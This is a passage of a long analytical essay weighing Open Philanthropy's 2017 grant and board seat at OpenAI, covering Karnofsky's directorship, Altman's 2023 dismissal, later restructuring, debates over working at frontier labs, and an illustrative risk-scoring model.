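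Better evidence of what the board seat achieved would look like the emails about a 2018 fundraising plan, which show who objected, when, and what happened next. In January 2018 OpenAI was considering raising money by selling a new cryptocurrency (an initial coin offering). Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns. Ten days later Musk refused to support the plan because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and the others dropped it. No similar evidence about Karnofsky appears to have come out.

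Many of the safety-minded staff also left while Karnofsky was a director. In late 2020, Dario Amodei said he would stay only if he could report directly to the board. Agreeing would have kept a leading safety advocate at OpenAI, and perhaps prevented or delayed the founding of Anthropic, a major competitor. This was one of the most important decisions of Karnofsky's time on the board, though it is unclear whether the board ever discussed it. Amodei was Karnofsky's brother-in-law, which had helped Karnofsky understand OpenAI but left him badly placed to argue for the request.

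Karnofsky resigned in the autumn of 2021. OpenAI issued no press release, but it removed his name from its website between October and November. According to Loeber, he cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. He had stayed on the board for most of a year after she left OpenAI around the end of 2020. He served about four and a half years in all, well beyond the grant's three-year term.

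### Who chose Helen Toner

OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September that Helen Toner was joining the board, and praised her expertise in AI policy. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and had worked at Open Philanthropy. OpenAI added her to its list of directors at about the time it removed Karnofsky, so Loeber inferred that he had picked her to take his seat. EA Crux Project's *Helen Toner* states that Karnofsky invited her to replace him, but gives no source.

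A commenter on Loeber's timeline replied that the agreement about the seat had lasted only three years. If so, Karnofsky could have nominated Toner in 2021 but could not have made the other directors accept her. He most likely recommended her and the others agreed, partly because she was well qualified. The grant would then have helped her get onto the board, but Open Philanthropy had no authority over what she did there, and her duty as a director was to OpenAI's mission.

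The case for crediting Karnofsky with McCauley's appointment is much weaker. She joined in November 2018, while he was a director, but Loeber could not find out how she was appointed. He noted that she and Toner both sat on the advisory board of GovAI, a research organisation that he says got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy. He thought this made their votes at OpenAI too predictable. But McCauley could have shared Open Philanthropy's views and still joined the board without Karnofsky's help.

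### The dismissal of Altman

Three directors left between January and July 2023: Reid Hoffman, Zilis, and Will Hurd, a former congressman. The six who remained could not agree on replacements. Altman then tried to get Toner removed over an academic paper in which she had mildly criticised OpenAI. In a comment quoted by Willison (2023), the pseudonymous writer Gwern explained that the board was split three to three if Sutskever sided with Altman and Brockman. Removing Toner would then have given Altman a majority of three to two, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and keep control permanently.

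Sutskever sided with the outside directors. According to Bloomberg, he testified that he had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year. On 17 November 2023, he, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board.

The directors' main complaint was that they could not supervise Altman. In her resignation thread, Toner said the decision to fire him was about the board's ability to oversee the company, and that they had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that at the 2026 trial, Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor" rather than any one act. McCauley spoke of resistance to oversight, lies, and warnings from OpenAI's senior managers. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

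The most striking example of the board being uninformed was the launch of ChatGPT, which Toner learned of from screenshots on Twitter. She testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. Zilis, who has children with Musk and was testifying for his side, said the whole board had been extremely concerned that nobody told it in advance. Toner also said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, while repeatedly presenting himself as having no financial interest in the company.

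Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also alleged that Altman had released a model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer, answering a hypothetical question, said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The jury never decided whether the allegation was true. DW reported that Molo confronted Altman with testimony from seven former OpenAI officials who said he was not trustworthy.

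The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they still lost within days, mainly because the staff opposed them. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that more than 750 employees, nearly the entire staff, threatened to resign and join Microsoft. Sutskever himself signed a petition to bring Altman back. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup".

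Although the structure OpenAI created in 2019 formally put the board in control, it also gave employees a financial reason to resist the board. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in non-profit law, pointed out that OpenAI had moved all the non-profit's original employees into the for-profit company. They had an interest in its success, and few people were left to stand up for the non-profit.

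But the directors also handled the dismissal badly. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). According to Toner, Murati had supplied some of the material behind the board's decision. Yet she wanted him back, because OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process that people could trust or been open about its reasons. If the directors had explained their decision more fully on the first day, they might have kept more of the staff on their side.

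Investors also put pressure on the directors. Vinod Khosla, who called himself OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote that the directors' misapplied "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it could offer the staff jobs. Zilis recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying at the time that the company was "below them, above them, around them". She found this terrifying because it was not what OpenAI's founders had fought for.

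Altman got his job back, and Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried the new directors did not have the same safety experience as the old ones. Murati said her problems with Altman continued after he returned.

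### How much of this belongs to the grant

Some of the grant's defenders count Altman's dismissal in its favour. One pointed out that traders on prediction markets thought for a while that Altman might stay out, and that if he had, nobody would call the grant's effect on governance underwhelming. This is a fair warning against judging the grant only by the result. But the defender is treating the 2023 board as Open Philanthropy's creation, when a long chain of events connects the two.

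The grant put Karnofsky on the board, and he probably recommended Toner. Her vote was needed to dismiss Altman, because only four of the six directors supported the dismissal and three would not have been a majority. Suppose there was a 95% chance that Karnofsky would not have been a director without the grant, a 60% chance that Toner would not have been appointed without him, and a 50% chance that another person in her seat would have refused to dismiss Altman. With these invented figures, the chance that the dismissal depended on the grant is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 29%. The dismissal depended just as much on the vote of Sutskever, a founder whom Open Philanthropy had no part in choosing.

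If the grant gets 29% of the credit for a serious attempt to hold Altman to account, it also gets 29% of the blame for the consequences. The attempt failed, and afterwards two safety-minded directors were gone and Altman was harder to challenge. For anyone who thinks the failure made OpenAI less safe, a smaller share for Open Philanthropy makes the grant easier to defend.

One commenter thought the real mistake was letting the influence lapse. They estimated that people who cared about AI safety made up about half the board at the start of 2023, and that none of them remained a year later. Another critic, in *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread*, objected to giving Altman money and credibility in exchange for a seat without first having good grounds to trust him. Open Philanthropy could have reduced both problems in 2017 by asking for a lasting right to nominate a director and a written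 right to information. OpenAI might have refused, but Open Philanthropy would then have learned something about how much influence it was getting.

Toner and McCauley lost faith in the arrangement. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reported that in May 2024 they wrote in The Economist that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice" even with every advantage, and called for regulation. They had an interest in blaming the structure rather than their own tactics. But McCauley had been "cautiously optimistic" about that structure when she joined, so she was also admitting that she had been wrong.

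### What the non-profit controls now

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The change removed the limit on investors' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company and can appoint and remove its directors.

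Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company's directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. These rules are closer to the bylaw Altman proposed in 2015 than anything OpenAI is known to have had while Karnofsky was on the board.

Inside Philanthropy (2026) noted that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company that the foundation is meant to hold to its mission. This overlap weakens the foundation's oversight. If the foundation ever wanted to remove the company's board, most of its directors would be voting to remove themselves.

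At the trial, Schizer argued that the non-profit had twice given up significant value, in a 2023 deal with Microsoft and in the 2025 restructuring, without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer asked whether there was any part of its mission the non-profit could not afford with a stake worth $200 billion. Schizer said it could have had more. The exchange has little bearing on safety, because money doesn't help a foundation supervise a company if its directors are unwilling to challenge the company's managers.

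The attorneys general got these terms without giving OpenAI any money, and California's attorney general also got the requirement that led to Christiano's appointment. Regulators could block the restructuring, while Open Philanthropy could only offer a grant that OpenAI was free to turn down. No public evidence connects the new safeguards to Karnofsky's years on the board.

### The missing review and the three questions

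Open Philanthropy had planned to review the grant in depth when its term ended in 2020, but does not appear to have published a review. Someone who couldn't find one on its website or the Effective Altruism Forum asked on the forum whether it existed. The only reply pointed out that OpenAI had become a capped-profit company with better ways to raise money.

The lack of a second grant could mean that OpenAI failed the review, as some people think, or equally that another $10 million a year would have brought little influence after Microsoft's $1 billion. Open Philanthropy may also have reviewed the grant privately. If it did, the review was awkward, because its chief executive would have been assessing his own work as a director of a lab where his wife and her brother had senior jobs. An outside reviewer would have been better placed.

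Without a published review, outsiders have to answer Open Philanthropy's three follow-up questions themselves.

The public evidence does not establish that the partnership concretely changed what OpenAI did, and its effect on Open Philanthropy's thinking is unclear. Karnofsky almost certainly learned something in more than four years on the board, but Open Philanthropy has not said what it would have believed or funded without the partnership. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them, which describes his efforts but doesn't show that they changed OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI published its Charter and released GPT-2 in stages while Karnofsky was a director, but nobody has shown that either decision needed pressure from the board, since Dario Amodei, Christiano and other staff were already arguing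 for caution every day.

OpenAI clearly passed the test of still being one of the few leading AI research groups. It published GPT-3 in May 2020, two months after the three years ended, and it is still a frontier lab. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for predicting this when some insiders expected OpenAI to fail. But OpenAI would have passed this test regardless of how good a director Karnofsky was.

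Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders seem to have agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that a careless race would increase the danger, since OpenAI put both concerns in its Charter. They agreed less about who should control the lab, if Altman's account of Karnofsky's annoyance in 2017 is right. The disagreement about control turned out to matter more. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 said he would not let them do their job, and did not accuse him of denying that AI was dangerous.

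### Karnofsky's defence and the confidential benefits

Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He accepted that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he called it "highly debatable" that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it had set some important precedents and was probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have existed in its place.

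He then said that the grant should be judged separately. Much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, he said, and this had brought benefits, though he did not describe any. The published transcript garbles the sentence in which he compared the grant with Open Philanthropy's others, so it is not clear how highly he rated it. He was speaking ten months before the board dismissed Altman, and might have answered differently afterwards.

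Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, so he had no obvious financial reason to praise OpenAI. But he did have a reason to think well of his own decision, and his argument about a worse company taking OpenAI's place applies more to OpenAI's founding than to the grant. Even if that argument is right, judging the grant still requires knowing what OpenAI would have done with a different director in his seat.

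One commenter on the forum recalled an Open Philanthropy researcher saying that the grant had led to positive changes and that she didn't think it was a bad decision in retrospect, but that a non-disclosure agreement kept her from giving details. Another commenter thought the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, measured by its impact. He argued that if it sped up the AI race by 0.001% but made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, that would be an amazingly good trade. He admitted that the true acceleration was probably much larger than 0.001%, and he gave no evidence for the 5%.

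Critics reply that nobody can score a benefit without knowing what it was. Constantin had this problem in mind when she warned in 2017 that a grant made for influence would be hard to audit. The undisclosed benefits could still be real, since directors owe their organisations confidentiality, and a director who persuades a chief executive to drop a bad idea usually does it quietly. But people who had spent years on a partnership would probably believe it had helped even if it had changed very little, so their assurances give outsiders only weak evidence.

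The little that is known about what Karnofsky learned on the board is not reassuring. In 2022 someone brought up OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements with him, contracts that stop people from criticising a company after they leave. He replied that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and that he hadn't signed one himself. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign such agreements or risk losing their shares. Karnofsky had left the board by the time he answered, and OpenAI may have introduced the practice late in his tenure or after it. But these agreements could silence the people best able to warn outsiders about safety, and a director responsible for safety and governance had good reason to ask about them.

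Open Philanthropy could still hire someone to interview the former directors in confidence and report publicly whether Karnofsky changed any important decision, without revealing which. OpenAI could also release the board's minutes from 2017 to 2021, since most of the commercial secrets in them must be worthless by now.

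## Whether safety endorsement made frontier racing respectable

The grant was public, unlike Karnofsky's work on the board. Critics think this publicity did harm of its own, because people who feared AI could take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work. In their account, when a trusted funder endorses a lab, researchers who worry about AI feel free to join it, and the lab gains their skills and a reputation for safety. Later founders then copy the pattern and start new labs that build AI to make it safe.

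The grant may not have caused any of this. The same things may have been happening before it was made.

### What the endorsement was worth

In 2017, Hoffman suspected that OpenAI had traded the board seat for an endorsement, since it could have got Karnofsky's advice just by inviting him to talk. He called the deal "mutual validation". OpenAI got the visible support of a funder known for worrying about AI, and Open Philanthropy got a say in OpenAI's direction.

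The blogger behind Aceso Under Glass replied in the comments that OpenAI already had funding, famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so she saw no evidence that it needed anyone's endorsement. She was right about the founders, but donors had paid only a small part of the $1 billion they had pledged. She also offered a more innocent explanation, which she admitted she had made up. OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky on the board anyway, and charged for the seat to give itself an excuse to refuse other organisations.

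Another commenter couldn't think of anyone who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman answered that he was worried about newcomers, not people who already knew the field. Someone who arrived a year later might see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants and take that as an endorsement. The newcomer might even see a consensus, because Open Philanthropy also funded the other safety groups and they had not spoken out clearly about OpenAI's problems.

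This is a good prediction because it could have been tested from 2018 onwards by asking the people it concerns, though nobody seems to have done so. Open Philanthropy clearly knew that people read grants as endorsements, since it had kept its 2016 grant to MIRI small for fear of seeming to endorse it too strongly.

### Career advice about OpenAI

The clearest evidence that safety-minded people were encouraged to join OpenAI comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good with their careers. It published its review of jobs at leading AI labs in June 2023, more than six years after the grant. The advantages it listed in that version included that many roles had a high potential for reducing risk and that an employee might shape the lab's approach to governance.

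By August 2024, 80,000 Hours had become more cautious about recommending jobs at frontier AI companies. The updated version of its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) changed "many roles" to "some roles" in the list of advantages, and its overall recommendation was "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours now advised readers not to take a job mainly to influence a company's culture or decisions. Open Philanthropy had paid for a board seat largely to gain that kind of influence, although a director has more power than an employee.

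80,000 Hours still thought some of these jobs were among the best available. Safety researchers inside a lab get stronger models, more computing power and better information, and they can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. But 80,000 Hours rejected the excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway. If a company picks you over the next candidate, you will probably do the work better, and so do more harm if the work is harmful. It also warned that colleagues might talk you out of your worries for bad reasons, and that high pay might keep you from leaving when you should.

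None of these arguments relies on Open Philanthropy having funded OpenAI. The grant may still have made the advisers more comfortable with the company, but they had plenty of other reasons for their advice.

The dispute sharpened in July 2024, when Raemon (2024) argued in the forum post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that OpenAI had forfeited any claim to free help with recruitment. Raemon cited the broken promise of computing power for the Superalignment team, the agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company, and Toner's account of how Altman had treated the board. Raemon added that, because of those agreements, earlier leavers' silence was poor evidence that they had been satisfied.

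Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI, but that a listing was not an endorsement. After that spring's news, the board stopped listing OpenAI jobs with a looser connection to safety and kept only those in information security and direct safety work. Barnes argued that even if OpenAI was reckless, the world was better off if nobody could steal its models.

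Raemon thought this a reasonable position on security jobs, but asked how 80,000 Hours would notice if OpenAI used the word "alignment" for ordinary product research. Raemon thought it 60% likely that one advertised alignment job was mostly product research. Barnes trusted the team's description of its work, but said he might stop listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research for about a year.

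One of the main careers services for people worried about AI directed them to jobs at OpenAI, some only loosely related to safety. Barnes narrowed the listings because of what OpenAI had done, which suggests that its conduct mattered more to him than who had funded it seven years earlier. It is unknown how many people took jobs at OpenAI because of the job board.

### Who joined, and why

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers, can't have joined because of the grant. Amodei arrived in mid-2016, and Christiano was already there when Open Philanthropy announced it. Both were advising Open Philanthropy, so their presence at OpenAI probably helped bring about the endorsement. It would therefore be easy to assume, wrongly, that a respected funder's backing had attracted OpenAI's strong safety team.

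When the founders discussed recruitment in their emails, they wrote about salaries, open publication and the need for impressive results. Good colleagues and interesting research might explain why the earliest recruits joined. Pay alone doesn't, because some could have earned far more at Google or Facebook. Money has since become a stronger motive, even for people who care about safety. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* suggests that it may be especially important to save money before AGI makes human intellectual work obsolete. It also points out that politicians and investors listen to people who have worked at a lab. Most of OpenAI's recruits plausibly came for the research or the pay, but nobody has published a count.

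The best evidence that a reputation for safety attracts staff concerns Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and that it had a safety team before it had a product. Its reputation also helped it recruit someone to make models more powerful. Jacob Coxon joined mainly because of Anthropic's safety reputation, according to Antonin (2026) in *Good people refuse to do bad things*. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data and acquires most of its abilities.

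This account matches what critics of legitimation describe, but it is second-hand and concerns one person. It is also weak evidence about the 2017 grant, because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. At most, the grant may have helped make working at any frontier lab seem normal to people who feared AI.

Open Philanthropy's own staff may have done more than its grant to make frontier racing seem normal. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was going to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He spoke only for himself, and after that research he probably didn't rely on the grant to form his views. But someone who knows less about the risks might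 be reassured by his move to Anthropic.

### How later labs used the same argument

OpenAI's founders argued that someone was going to build AGI, so it should be people who cared about the outcome. Anthropic makes a similar case. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially, so that other companies would compete on safety too. In 2024, Sutskever founded a company whose name, Safe Superintelligence, reflects the same idea.

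These founders had all worked at OpenAI, so they didn't need a grant announcement to learn the argument. DeepMind's founders had already combined trying to build AGI with demanding independent oversight, so OpenAI didn't invent the pattern either. The grant could have made the argument more persuasive to recruits and investors, but it can't have started it.

Some evidence suggests that the race to the top worked for a while. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which set out the precautions it would take as its models became more capable. 80,000 Hours thought this had influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies over the following year. But *'Not a safe AI company'* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, said in November 2026 that Anthropic had weakened the policy in February by dropping its commitments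 to pause even if its rivals did not. Competitors that copied the original policy may copy this change too.

### How worrying about AI became respectable

Open Philanthropy wanted the grant to make safety research more respectable among machine learning researchers, and such research did become much more respectable. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote publicly that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade. Around the end of that month, Altman and Amodei spoke about recent AI incidents at the UN Security Council. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said their speeches were very similar to his own.

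It is hard to tell how much the grant did to make frontier racing respectable. In the comments on Hoffman's post, the Aceso Under Glass blogger wrote that AI safety was already getting mainstream recognition in April 2017, only weeks after the announcement. She thought the money was going to socially acceptable newcomers, while people who had worried early and suffered socially for it were still regarded as weirdos. Another commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy might be backing OpenAI partly to distance the field from Yudkowsky's combative manner. If so, the grant could have made both safety work and frontier labs respectable by linking the two.

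Bengio credits ChatGPT with changing his mind. He had long told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would deal with it, but he writes that he could no longer believe this once ChatGPT came out. His change of mind is therefore an effect of OpenAI's founding, and he doesn't attribute any of it to Open Philanthropy.

### The calls to leave

By late 2026 many people who had once seen the labs as allies were telling others to stay away. Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, two months before his shares would have vested, and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere but believed that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

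Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, the outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. If he is right, a recruit may learn little about how safe a lab is from its good reputation.

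On 8 October, in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) asked safety-minded staff to quit. He acknowledged "real reasons to continue", especially insiders' information and resources. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicted with preparing the next model for release. He also rejected the argument that a company must win because China or an American rival would be worse, because he thought nobody was prepared to safely build the AI they were racing to develop.

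Bengio invited those who left to join groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he planned to raise billions more. His plan resembles OpenAI's in 2015, when OpenAI was also a non-profit with no shareholders, recruiting worried researchers to build a safer kind of AI. LawZero may keep to its purpose, but its supporters should be able to say what would stop it from changing as OpenAI did when it needed billions.

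*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning about the danger, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. It concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The signatories included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and Geoffrey Irving, the former OpenAI safety researcher.

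The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the centre as joining a coalition. But in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that the centre had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. The signatories' aims differed, as they included both people campaigning for a pause and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, and some run their own technology companies. Their signatures are good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic's safety claims, but weaker evidence that they share one view of the danger.

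The statement also didn't keep investors away from Anthropic, which raised more than $81 billion the next day. By 2026, then, a frontier lab could raise money without the approval of much of the safety movement. An endorsement could have mattered much more to OpenAI in 2017, when it had about 60 staff and depended on donations.

### The replies of those who stay

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon's resignation differed from earlier ones because some of those who stayed at Anthropic agreed with Coxon about the danger. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best", but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He evidently thinks he can do more good by staying, since his estimate of the risk would otherwise be a reason to leave.

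Coxon described his former colleagues as more resigned. They accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was to make their own work as safe as possible. Even Nate Soares, MIRI's president and a signatory of the statement, said in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that he had no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology if you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he thought anyone who took on that responsibility also had to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seemed to require it.

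The case for leaving depends on the job. A pretraining researcher's resignation may delay the lab's next model a little, while a security engineer's may make the model easier to steal. Both lend the company some respectability by staying, so Bengio's argument applies to both, but it has to outweigh a larger loss when the security engineer leaves.

### Telling the grant's effect from the founding's

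The 2026 resignations and signatures show how opinion changed, but they can't show what effect the grant had in 2017. Other records could show that, and most of them probably still exist.

| Record | What would point to the grant | What would point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dated applications and job offers, 2016–2019 | Applications from safety-minded people rose soon after March 2017, and rose less at DeepMind | They were already rising before the announcement, or rose as fast at DeepMind |
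| Notes from 80,000 Hours' advice sessions | Advisers or clients mentioned the grant as a reason to trust OpenAI | They mentioned its founders, its research or its Charter |
| A survey of people who received offers from OpenAI | Many say the grant reassured them and can name the job they would otherwise have taken | Few had heard of it |
| Early recruitment and fundraising documents from later labs | Founders pointed to Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI | They pointed to OpenAI's results or their own experience there |

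The comparison with DeepMind matters because interest in AI safety was growing everywhere. Suppose safety-minded people made up 10% of OpenAI's applicants in the year before the grant and 18% in the year after, while DeepMind's share rose from 8% to 13%. OpenAI's share rose by 8 percentage points and DeepMind's by 5. On these invented figures, the grant might explain 3 points of OpenAI's increase, and the other 5 would probably have happened without it. Even the 3 points could be due to something else that happened at OpenAI that year. The method would also miss part of the effect if the grant had made people more willing to work at any lab, including DeepMind.

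A survey could detect that wider effect, but people's memories of 2017 may have shifted over nine years to fit what they now think of OpenAI. The interviewer should ask what made them trust or distrust the company before mentioning the grant. The survey should also include people who turned down jobs at OpenAI. If they were as likely to have known about the grant as those who accepted, it probably didn't persuade many people to join.

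## Adding up the effects and recording them as data

Most of the records that could settle these questions are private, so anyone who wants a total has to guess some of the amounts. Writing down the guesses is still useful, because two people who disagree about OpenAI can then see where their guesses differ.

### A score sheet for the founding

In percentage points of catastrophe risk, the effects of founding OpenAI add up to

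change in risk = (acceleration in months × risk added per month) + effect of rivalry − safety gains − gain from spreading power.

A positive total means that OpenAI made a catastrophe more likely. It equals R₁ − R₀, which is the score with its sign reversed.

One event can have two effects, and each should go into the sum once. If fear of OpenAI made Google train a stronger model sooner, the lost months count as acceleration. If it also made Google test the model less, the extra danger counts as rivalry. The last term covers the founders' fear that Google would control AGI alone, with an abuse of power counted as some fraction of a catastrophe.

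Nobody has measured the risk added per month. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much time safety researchers might have. The most ambitious plan relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years. A plan in which the US government secures the time allows one to three years, and one that depends on a leading company's own head start allows two to nine months. If ten extra years of safety work lowered the risk by 30 percentage points, an average month would be worth 0.25 points. But a month lost from a nine-month lead would matter a lot, while a month lost in 2019 probably mattered less, because the models that researchers most needed to study did not exist yet.

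The next table fills in the sum for three people. The figures illustrate opinions that real people hold, but none of those people has endorsed the figures.

| | Severe critic | Defender | Someone who thinks OpenAI changed little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration in months | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Risk added per month | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Risk from acceleration | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Effect of rivalry | 6.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
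| Safety gains | 0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Gain from spreading power | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Change in risk** | **+9.0** | **−1.0** | **+0.1** |

The severe critic resembles Yudkowsky. Rivalry has the largest figure in the severe critic's column because Yudkowsky's main complaint is that OpenAI's launch destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation. According to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he said on April Fools' Day 2022 that he put humanity's chance of survival at 0%, and TIME took him seriously.

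An estimate that low limits how much harm he can blame on OpenAI. Risk can't rise above 100%, so OpenAI can have removed at most the chance of survival there was without it. The table uses a 10% chance without OpenAI and a 1% chance with it, a difference of 9 percentage points. Anyone who thinks humanity was already doomed by 2015 has to give OpenAI a total of zero.

The defender's view resembles Critch's. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, he put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20% overall, but below 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI. Suppose such an effort would raise the chance of survival from 10% to 60%. His figures then imply a 20% chance that the effort happens, since 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. If OpenAI's useful but fallible products raised the chance of the effort from 16% to 20%, they lowered the risk by 0.04 × 50 = 2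 percentage points. The table adds half a point for OpenAI's other safety work.

Critch was one of OpenAI's warmest defenders in 2023, but he did not share the confidence in having many AIs that led Musk and Altman to found it, so the defender's case gets no credit for spreading power. He put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI at 15% to 25%, but gave about 50% to a slower disaster in which many AI systems, each obeying its own users, together run the economy in a way that kills everyone through pollution, shortages and war. A new lab might lower the first risk and raise the second.

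The third person thinks Google, Meta or some start-up would soon have done most of what OpenAI did. One month of acceleration is the top of the range Christiano gave in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* for the ChatGPT launch alone, so it is a low figure for the whole company. The total of +0.1 is too close to zero for its sign to mean much.

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues against this reasoning, claiming that advancing AI capabilities can do much more harm than it seems to, even if others were likely to do similar work soon afterwards. One reason to agree is that small accelerations add up. If twelve labs each bring AI forward by a month, AI arrives a year early, though each lab excuses itself because the others were close behind.

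### Which inputs flip the sign

The critic and the defender disagree about nearly every input, but some disagreements matter much more than others. The table below swaps their values for one input at a time to show which matter most.

| Input exchanged | Defender's total with the critic's figure | Critic's total with the defender's figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | +9.0 |
| Acceleration in months | −0.4 | +7.5 |
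| Risk added per month | −0.1 | +7.2 |
| Effect of rivalry | +4.1 | +3.9 |
| Safety gains | +1.5 | +6.5 |

People have tried harder to estimate acceleration than anything else in the sum, but doubling it to 12 months leaves the defender's total negative. Using the critic's figure for rivalry would make the total positive, as would removing the safety gains or assuming that OpenAI's products raised the chance of a regulatory effort by less than 2 points instead of 4. The 4 points may be too high, since Christiano was still calling for international coordination in September 2026.

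Replacing any one of the critic's figures with the defender's still leaves the critic's estimate of the net effect negative. The founders' argument about power would not help much either, because someone who thinks an accident is almost certain will doubt that Google would ever have had a safe AGI to abuse. If the chance of survival were 10% without OpenAI and 1% with it, OpenAI would break even only if a Google monopoly destroyed 90% of the value of a safe outcome and OpenAI prevented all of that loss.

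A reader who can't choose between the three columns could take a weighted average. If the defender and the third person get equal weight, the average comes out harmful once the critic gets about 5% of the total weight, because the critic's figures are much larger. This is a reason to be careful about founding labs, but it also shows a weakness of averaging, because whoever gives the most extreme number can nearly decide the result. Musk's fears in 2015 would have justified an extreme number on the other side. If he had given OpenAI a total of −9 for preventing a Google dictatorship, and a reader trusted him as much as Yudkowsky, the two would cancel out.

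### The grant's score

For the grant, the sum is

change in risk = (OpenAI's total × the grant's share of influence) + legitimation − what the board seat achieved.

The grant's share of influence is much smaller than its share of OpenAI's budget, because other donors might have replaced the money. Suppose there was a 25% chance that nobody would have replaced it, and that OpenAI would then have had 4% less effect on the world. The grant's share of influence would then be 0.25 × 0.04, or 1%. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant at effectively zero, so he would reject any share close to 100%.

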